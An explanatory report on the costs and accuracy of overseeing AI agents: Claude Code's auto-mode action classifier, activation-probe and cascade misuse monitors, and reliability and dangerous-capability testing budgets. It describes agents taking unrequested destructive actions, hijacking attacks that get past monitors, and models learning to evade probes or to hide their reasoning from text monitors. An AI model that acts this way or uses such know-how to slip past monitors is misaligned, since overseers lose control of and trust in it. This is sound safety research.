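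Stage two reviews only the actions that stage one flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch anything stage one missed. Adding it can therefore only increase the number of misses or leave it unchanged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but each change's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

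The 17% figure is also quite uncertain. It is about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### What happens after a block

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% matters in a long episode. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n checked actions is:

chance of a false block = 1 − 0.996^n

If every block ended the session, false blocks would end 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions. With stage one alone, almost no sessions of that length would finish.

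Auto mode therefore returns the block to the agent as a tool result, with instructions to look for a safer way to continue and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

With 100,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2, an extra call costs about 2.7 cents. If the agent waited for the user instead, the cache could expire, and rebuilding it would cost $1.00. The agent would also get nothing done until the user returned, possibly the next morning.

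Retries are so cheap that Anthropic's decision to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms may seem odd. In a session with 200 checked actions, stage one alone would wrongly block 17 on average, compared with 0.8 for both stages, and the extra retries would cost about 44 cents per session. If one in every 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, using stage one alone would stop one more dangerous action every 48 sessions. The extra retries over those sessions would cost about $21, far less than deleting the wrong database would.

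But false blocks do more than cause retries. Some tasks can't be completed without the blocked action. An average of 17 false blocks is also close to the limit of 20, so many sessions would go back to asking the user. If that happened often, users might turn the checks off completely.

False blocks are probably not independent in practice. If the classifier has no information that a storage server belongs to the user's company, it may block every attempt to use that server. Companies can reduce these repeated blocks by listing the servers and services they trust. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, whether correct or false.

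### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

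The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

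Using the classifier and this kind of human approval together would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Adding the approval step would therefore take a lot of human effort for little improvement.

The difference in cost per dangerous action caught is even larger. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Having a person review 1,000 actions at five seconds each costs $167. People catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so each one caught costs about $1,200. The classifier's 1,000 checks cost $4.80, or about $5.40 per dangerous action caught.

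Real developers might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer who has spent years on a system may immediately recognize the name of its production database. But users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use, which gives little reason to think that most of them read requests carefully. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, so the study is weaker evidence about borderline actions, where the classifier may also do worse.

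Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the study's result, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Who pays for the check

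On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. It also stopped counting the classifier's calls toward the usage limits on these fixed-price plans (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said at launch that the check might have a small effect on token use and cost. Even a small charge gives users a reason to avoid the check, especially when they can turn off all permission checks for free. Someone who did so in the 100-call session would save 19 cents and avoid false blocks, while other people would bear much of the added risk.

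The charge for checks is a larger obstacle for cheap agents, because the checks can cost more than the agent's work. If GPT-6 Luna ran the 100-call session for 9 cents, 40 checks by Sonnet 5 would cost about twice as much as the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of auto mode with an inexpensive agent model and a substitute classifier. It estimates that the checks, which averaged 6.2 per task, cost up to 5.5 cents per task, compared with 0.35 cents for the agent. The estimate ignores caching, so the real difference would be smaller.

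Anthropic can recover some of the cost because auto mode lets agents do more. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If a customer who pays by the token runs 6% more work, the extra revenue at list prices would cover the checks in the example. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so Anthropic has to absorb the cost of their checks or recover it through subscription prices.

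Auto mode has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. For many customers who pay by the token, Anthropic's servers now run the check as part of the agent's ordinary requests, so there are no separate classifier calls to bill. If the servers can't review a session, for example because a company's network software removes the review request, Claude Code makes separate classifier calls, which some accounts still pay for.

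The default probably matters as much as the price. Before the change, developers had to know about auto mode and choose it, but now the check runs unless they turn it off.

A provider that pays for every check has a reason to make checks cheaper, even if they become less accurate. Users would have trouble noticing, because a harmful action that the check misses looks the same as a safe one until something goes wrong. Regularly published error rates, preferably from outside testers, would make a loss of accuracy harder to hide.

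### When a person should still review

Most of the evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic or from companies it hired. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against synthetic attacks. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, no attempt to hijack Anthropic's newest models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

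Wu, Chen and colleagues report less favorable results. Of the tasks designed to lead agents into harmful actions, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Sonnet, and the agents without approval ran in a different program, so the comparison doesn't measure the deployed product. But it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the classifier model and the kind of task.

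Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Suppose a careful five-minute review costs $10 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of the dangerous actions that the classifier misses. If 1% of such changes are dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, the review pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than about $7,400. A mistake in a production database can easily cost more than that, but almost no mistake in a scratch folder would.

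Some auto mode users already work this way. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use auto mode, but their settings block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

Fixed rules like these also protect against losing instructions to compaction, a problem the classifier shares with the agent. If a user says "don't push" during a session, the classifier treats it as a reason to block any attempt to upload code. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation on each check, so compaction can remove it, much as Summer Yue believes happened with her inbox. A rule in the settings file survives compaction and costs nothing to apply.

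## Monitors cheap enough to run on all traffic

Auto mode checks an agent's riskier actions for the user. A provider also wants to catch users who misuse its models, for example to plan a cyberattack, which requires monitoring almost all of its traffic. Having a second, about equally capable language model read everything the first one reads and writes could double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet still raises inference costs by about 25%.

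### Reading the history twice

A monitor for an agent usually needs the history, because the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares several designs, most of which reread the conversation at every message or every agent response. The cost of such a monitor grows the same way the agent's does.

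Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 monitors the 100-call session priced earlier and writes almost nothing. The monitor needs its own cache because its instructions differ from the agent's. Even if that cache works on every call, the monitor costs $2.56, or 76% of the agent's $3.36. In the 400-call session, it costs $21.67, or 87% of the agent's cost.

Running the monitor less often saves money but can miss the messages in which the harm happens. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful run from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completed the harm. In runs where an outsider had hijacked the agent, the median stretch was two messages long. A monitor that ran on every tenth message would land in a stretch of that length about a fifth of the time.

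A small model costs much less to run as a monitor. GPT-6 Luna could reread the whole 100-call session at every step for about 8 cents. But small models tend to miss more, and the cost still grows quadratically with the number of calls.

A probe avoids the rereading. It is a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. These are the lists of numbers that each layer already computes for each token. If the cache holds, the model computes them only once per token, so the probe processes each token once and its total compute grows in proportion to the length of the history. Over the 100-call session, it processes 119,000 tokens instead of 6.95 million.

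### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the user's request and another read the model's response. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system added 23% to the compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

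Testers found weaknesses in this design, so the researchers built an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request while the model is still writing. It cost 50% more than the older system, but testers found high-risk weaknesses about half as often per attempt. A weakness counted as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

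To reduce the cost, the researchers turned to a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one, so if the large one costs 1 per exchange:

average cost = 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, even though it is the cheaper model.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline made the updated second stage alone three times cheaper than the exchange classifier, and adding the first stage cut the cost by a further factor of 1.8. The formula gives 2.3 for that last factor, and the difference may be due to the published proportions being approximate.

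Even if the first stage had passed on no exchanges, the cost would have fallen by only 23%, so any larger saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

Anthropic's probe takes the activations from every layer of the model. It multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training, then adds up the results and a constant, b:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

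A second formula turns the score into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −4 gives about 2%.

For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. The probe needs two operations per number, or about 377,000 per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many. Over all 119,000 tokens of the 100-call session, the probe would need about 45 billion operations, fewer than the roughly 54 billion Gemma needs to process a single token.

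Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the name of a dangerous pathogen might score high in an ordinary history essay. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average score of the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. Without averaging, the one high token would give a probability above 99.9%.

In deployment, the probe uses a moving average instead:

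new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average responds to new scores. The software only has to store one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

The probe has to classify an exchange before it ends, but each training label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm toward 50% for that paragraph, because half of its examples are labeled harmful. The training loss instead gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. With the paper's settings, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

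### The production system

In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. Combining them works well because the mistakes of the probe and the text classifier are less correlated than those of two text classifiers.

The researchers tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. Because the probe costs almost nothing to run, the average cost was about 0.055 in the units used above, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

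| System | Compute relative to the older system | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. If the older system still added 23% to the compute, the final system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different Claude models.

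The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. When the researchers retested a version of the older system, it refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk weakness in the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. They found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the paid program also found no such attack on the cascade without a probe, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

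As with auto mode's false blocks, even rare refusals add up over a long session. If flags were independent, a rate of 0.38% per call would produce at least one flag in 32% of 100-call sessions, compared with 5% of sessions at a rate of 0.05%. In practice, flags probably cluster in subjects such as biology, and most coding agents would never trigger one.

The second stage also brings back some rereading. If a separate classifier read the full history on 5.5% of the calls in the 100-call session, it would read about 380,000 tokens. At Luna's input price that costs about 4 cents, or 1% of the session's cost. A longer session would have more of these readings, and each would cover more text, so this part of the cost still grows quadratically.

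### Google's probe and its 8%

Kramár and colleagues studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work because a security engineer and a criminal may ask almost the same question. Their probes used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classified only the user's input.

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for all of them, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

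Those two figures look inconsistent, since 8% of the cases should cost at least a twelfth as much as all of them. The difference is probably due to prompt length. Some test prompts were under 10,000 tokens and others averaged over 900,000, so a cascade that passes on mostly short prompts saves much more than the share of cases suggests.

A monitor with lower error can still miss many attacks, because the error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare. The error bars are also wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade's accuracy advantage over Flash is uncertain. Its cost advantage is much clearer, because a probe alone costs over 10,000 times less than a language model.

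### Why long histories are a problem

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, a 200-token prompt averages 2, and the probe flags it. A 100,000-token prompt containing the same harmful request averages about −0.99, and the probe misses it. An agent's history resembles the second prompt because it is full of files and test reports.

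The table shows some of Kramár and colleagues' results. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in its average. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
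| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Sliding-window probe, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |

Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem for the attention probe but cost 22 times as much. A single layer's activations take up 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, or about 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. The full training set did not fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

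The sliding-window probe did nearly as well without this training. But looking for the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, which have more places where one can occur. One probe that used the highest single-token scores caught all of the harmful long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

Small language models have trouble with long prompts too. Flash Lite missed more than half of the harmful long prompts, so a cheap text monitor isn't necessarily a safe substitute for a probe.

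None of these methods worked well against determined attackers. The sliding-window probe missed 42.5% of a set of automated attacks, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defense. Google still used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini alongside other protections.

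### Probes trained on agents

More recent work trains probes directly on agents' transcripts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-weight model from Reflection AI. They divided transcripts into more than a million chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk separately, so the probe can learn that a request was harmful but the model's refusal was not.

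This probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and keeps a small summary of what it has processed, which it updates at every token. The summary stays the same size throughout a session, so each token takes the same amount of computation.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor that used Kimi K3. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless transcripts. They also replayed recorded adaptive attacks on Beam. If every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But a live attacker could adjust to the new probe and would probably succeed more often.

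With 64 users at once, the probe reduced output by 0.6%, but that figure excludes the extra GPU the probe ran on. If Beam occupied eight GPUs, the extra one would add 12.5% to the hardware, unless several copies of the model shared it.

Reviewing false alarms could cost more than the hardware. Suppose a provider handles a million harmless agent sessions a day and a person spends two minutes on each flag. The reviews would take about 1,700 hours a day at a 5% false positive rate and about 17 hours at 0.05%. Ordinary traffic should trigger fewer flags than the researchers' deliberately difficult transcripts, but a probe at this setting would still need a second stage before human review.

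Running many probes at once also takes little extra compute. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's activations and kept 97% to 98% of the model's normal throughput. A provider could therefore watch for many kinds of trouble at once. However, the probes' accuracy averaged only about 80% across 24 tasks, and more probes mean more false alarms. If 1,000 probes each wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and their errors were independent, 39% of harmless exchanges would get at least one flag.

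### Catching an agent's own mistakes

Anthropic and Google built these systems to catch users with harmful aims. *AI safety at the frontier*, in its January 2026 paper highlights, notes that neither system deals with misalignment, where the model itself behaves in ways its developers or users don't want. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should also catch an agent's mistakes and unauthorized actions, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

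The same savings apply to monitoring agents for mistakes. A probe would reuse the same activations, and a cascade would still reserve the expensive model for a few cases. The training examples are harder to transfer. A request for a weapon is recognizable from its content, but whether deleting a folder is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. If the agent has misunderstood the user, its activations may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

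Activations may still help to predict that a run will fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a cascade of probes that stops failing runs early, and gives a formula for when it pays for itself:

episodes to break even = setup cost ÷ (share of cost saved × cost per episode − monitoring cost per episode)

If setup costs $500, early stopping saves 10% of a $3.36 session, and monitoring costs 1 cent per session, the savings cover the setup cost after about 1,500 sessions. The formula leaves out runs that would have succeeded if the probes hadn't stopped them. The study also didn't measure the cost of running the probes in a live service, so the token savings may not reduce spending by the same proportion.

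OpenAI already monitors its own agents with a cascade that starts with activation probes (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). A model then reviews cases, an agent investigates them, a further automated investigation follows, and people handle the response.

Using a probe to train the model could make the probe less reliable. If training penalizes the model whenever the probe flags it, the model may learn to avoid the activations that trigger the probe without changing its behavior. A provider that wants to keep using a probe for monitoring therefore has a reason to keep it out of training.

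Apart from cost, one reason to read activations is that monitors reading a model's text may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

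Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. These tools could give a reviewer more information than a probe's single score, though generating text probably costs more than computing a score. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

Most developers can't add a probe because providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers access to their models' activations. These developers depend on whatever monitoring the provider runs. A developer who hosts an open-weight model can install a probe but has to pay to train and test it.

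## What it costs to test an agent

Monitors look for failures while people are using an agent. Developers also test agents before release, and each test run costs money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They mostly used agent programs built for each benchmark, and tried a general-purpose program on three. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

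Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports each entry's cost beside its accuracy, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues recommended in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). The table gives four pairs of results from the leaderboard's website. Each cost is for one pass through the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Cheaper agent | Score and cost | More expensive agent | Score and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
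| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 in SeeAct | 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use | 40.0%, $1,577 |
| SciCode | o4-mini, low effort | 9.2%, $1.74 | o3, with tools | 9.2%, $111 |
| TAU-bench Airline | o4-mini, high effort | 56.0%, $11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.0%, $42 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high effort | 72.0%, $464 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0%, $1,351 |

On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper agent did at least as well as the most expensive one. On six benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, so the expensive agents' poor value came largely from differences in token prices.

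Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems, because they ran each combination only once, and chance alone can easily move a score by six or seven points on a benchmark with 50 tasks. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

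A web agent scores zero whether it gives no answer or leaks the user's credit card number. The researchers used a language model to search the logs for behavior that the scores don't show, and found agents booking flights with the wrong card. They also found that one agent program for TAU-bench had real test questions in its prompt. They had already paid for the runs with that program and had to throw them out.

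The leaderboard now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. It has also declared one benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on it using Claude Code, which rose to 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grading.

### Running the same task again

In the first results of that work, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. The models' release dates span about two years, and over that time accuracy rose much faster than reliability. One of the measures was outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, then:

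consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds k times in a row on the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) estimates it from n runs with c successes by counting the possible groups of k runs:

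pass^k = (groups of k successful runs) ÷ (all groups of k runs)

If an agent succeeds at a task in four of five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The estimate for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on TAU-bench, but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been under 2%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company could safely give it the tasks it solves almost every time, but a single run per task wouldn't show which ones those are. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

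### Three thousand clean runs

Five or eight runs can reveal an agent that fails a fifth of the time. They say almost nothing about one that deletes the wrong database once in 1,000 sessions. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ n

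A tester who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate, all n runs would be clean less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. At $13 a run, about what the exe.dev session cost, testing one model in one setting would cost $39,000.

The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) calculates the median cost of an airline customer service task on the leaderboard as $0.44. The costs of the two longest tasks come from Hugging Face and are for OpenAI's older o1 models.

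| Task | Cost per run | To show under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service request | $0.44 | $132 | $1,320 | $13,200 |
| Coding session | $13 | $3,900 | $39,000 | $390,000 |
| Machine learning contest, 24 hours | $73 | $22,000 | $220,000 | $2.2 million |
| Replicating a research paper, 12 hours | $400 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

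Cheaper tokens would help less with the day-long contest than with the coding session, because renting a GPU accounts for $36 of its $73.

These costs assume that the agent never fails during the test. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4,750 runs to show the same thing. Even a good agent will often fail at least once. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs comfortably meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 13,400 runs.

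Checking the runs for failures also costs money. If a person spends two minutes on each of 3,000 transcripts, at $120 an hour, the review costs $12,000, nine times as much as running the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used a much cheaper method, having a language model look for harmful actions. But if the model misses a fifth of the failures, the tester needs 3,750 clean runs instead of 3,000.

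The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hundred runs of each of 30 tasks make 3,000 runs, but runs of the same task tend to fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the formula for correlated votes makes them equivalent to about 275 independent runs, enough to show a failure rate below about 1.1%. Running each task only once may miss failures in a task that usually goes well. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models gave unsafe responses about 5.5% of the time even with randomness set to zero. A prompt with that failure rate would produce no unsafe responses in five runs about three quarters of the time.

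Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should change someone's mind. About 300 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, so many existing safety benchmarks are large enough to rule out common failures. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, they should still put the chance of the higher rate at 44%.

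Even a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because an agent that runs a million sessions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take 3 million coding sessions, which would cost $39 million.

### When the tokens run out

Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem. They are meant to show whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network, but a cheap test may end before the model succeeds.

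The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than most testers allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average and at most $60, so five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500.

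A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

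Larger budgets don't always matter this much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared scores at the budgets testers usually use with scores at much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
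| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens not helping, perhaps because a model answering medical questions cannot check its work, whereas a model attacking a computer can see whether the attack succeeded.

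### Choosing a limit

AISI and Irregular suggest comparing the cost per success under different token limits. At low limits the cost is high because few runs succeed. It falls as the limit increases, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. Suppose a limit of 10 million tokens gives a 10% success rate at $4 a run, 50 million gives 30% at $10, and 200 million gives 33% at $30. The cost per success is $40, then $33, then $91, so 50 million would be the best of the three limits by this measure.

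That is a sensible way to estimate the cost of an attack, but it is less suitable for finding out what a model can do, because in this example it misses the last three points. A well-funded attacker might pay $91 for a success, and others may be able to afford it once prices fall.

For this purpose, the tester can check whether the score is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase:

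remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ 0.301

They treat remaining growth of less than one point as a plateau. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the remaining growth is about 10 points, so the token limit is too low. All ten models they examined on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks.

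Some tests may never reach a plateau at an affordable price. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that every agent kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, though each tenfold increase eventually added less than separate attempts would have. When a test doesn't reach a plateau, the tester can still publish the whole curve of performance against tokens, so that nobody mistakes the last point for the model's limit.

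### Ways to spend less

The simplest saving is to use fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since a task that almost every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The smaller tests still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even for agent programs whose results hadn't been used to choose the tasks. They were much worse at predicting the agents' actual scores, which is fine for choosing between two products, but safety testing requires the actual failure rate. The method also drops the tasks that agents nearly always pass, where a rare failure would be most surprising.

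Stopping early can save more. A tester who requires 3,000 clean runs can reject an agent at its first failure. If the agent fails once in 100 runs, that takes 100 runs on average and costs $1,300 instead of $39,000. A safe agent still has to complete the full test, so the savings come mostly from rejecting bad ones. Testers can also end individual runs that seem stuck. McFadyen and colleagues did so when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. A stricter rule would save more tokens but might have cut off some of the late successes AISI found.

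Testers can answer some questions from recorded runs, without making new model calls. McFadyen and colleagues gave every run a large token budget, then worked out from the logs what each model would have scored with any smaller budget. This method can't give scores for larger budgets, because the logs don't show what a model would have done with more tokens.

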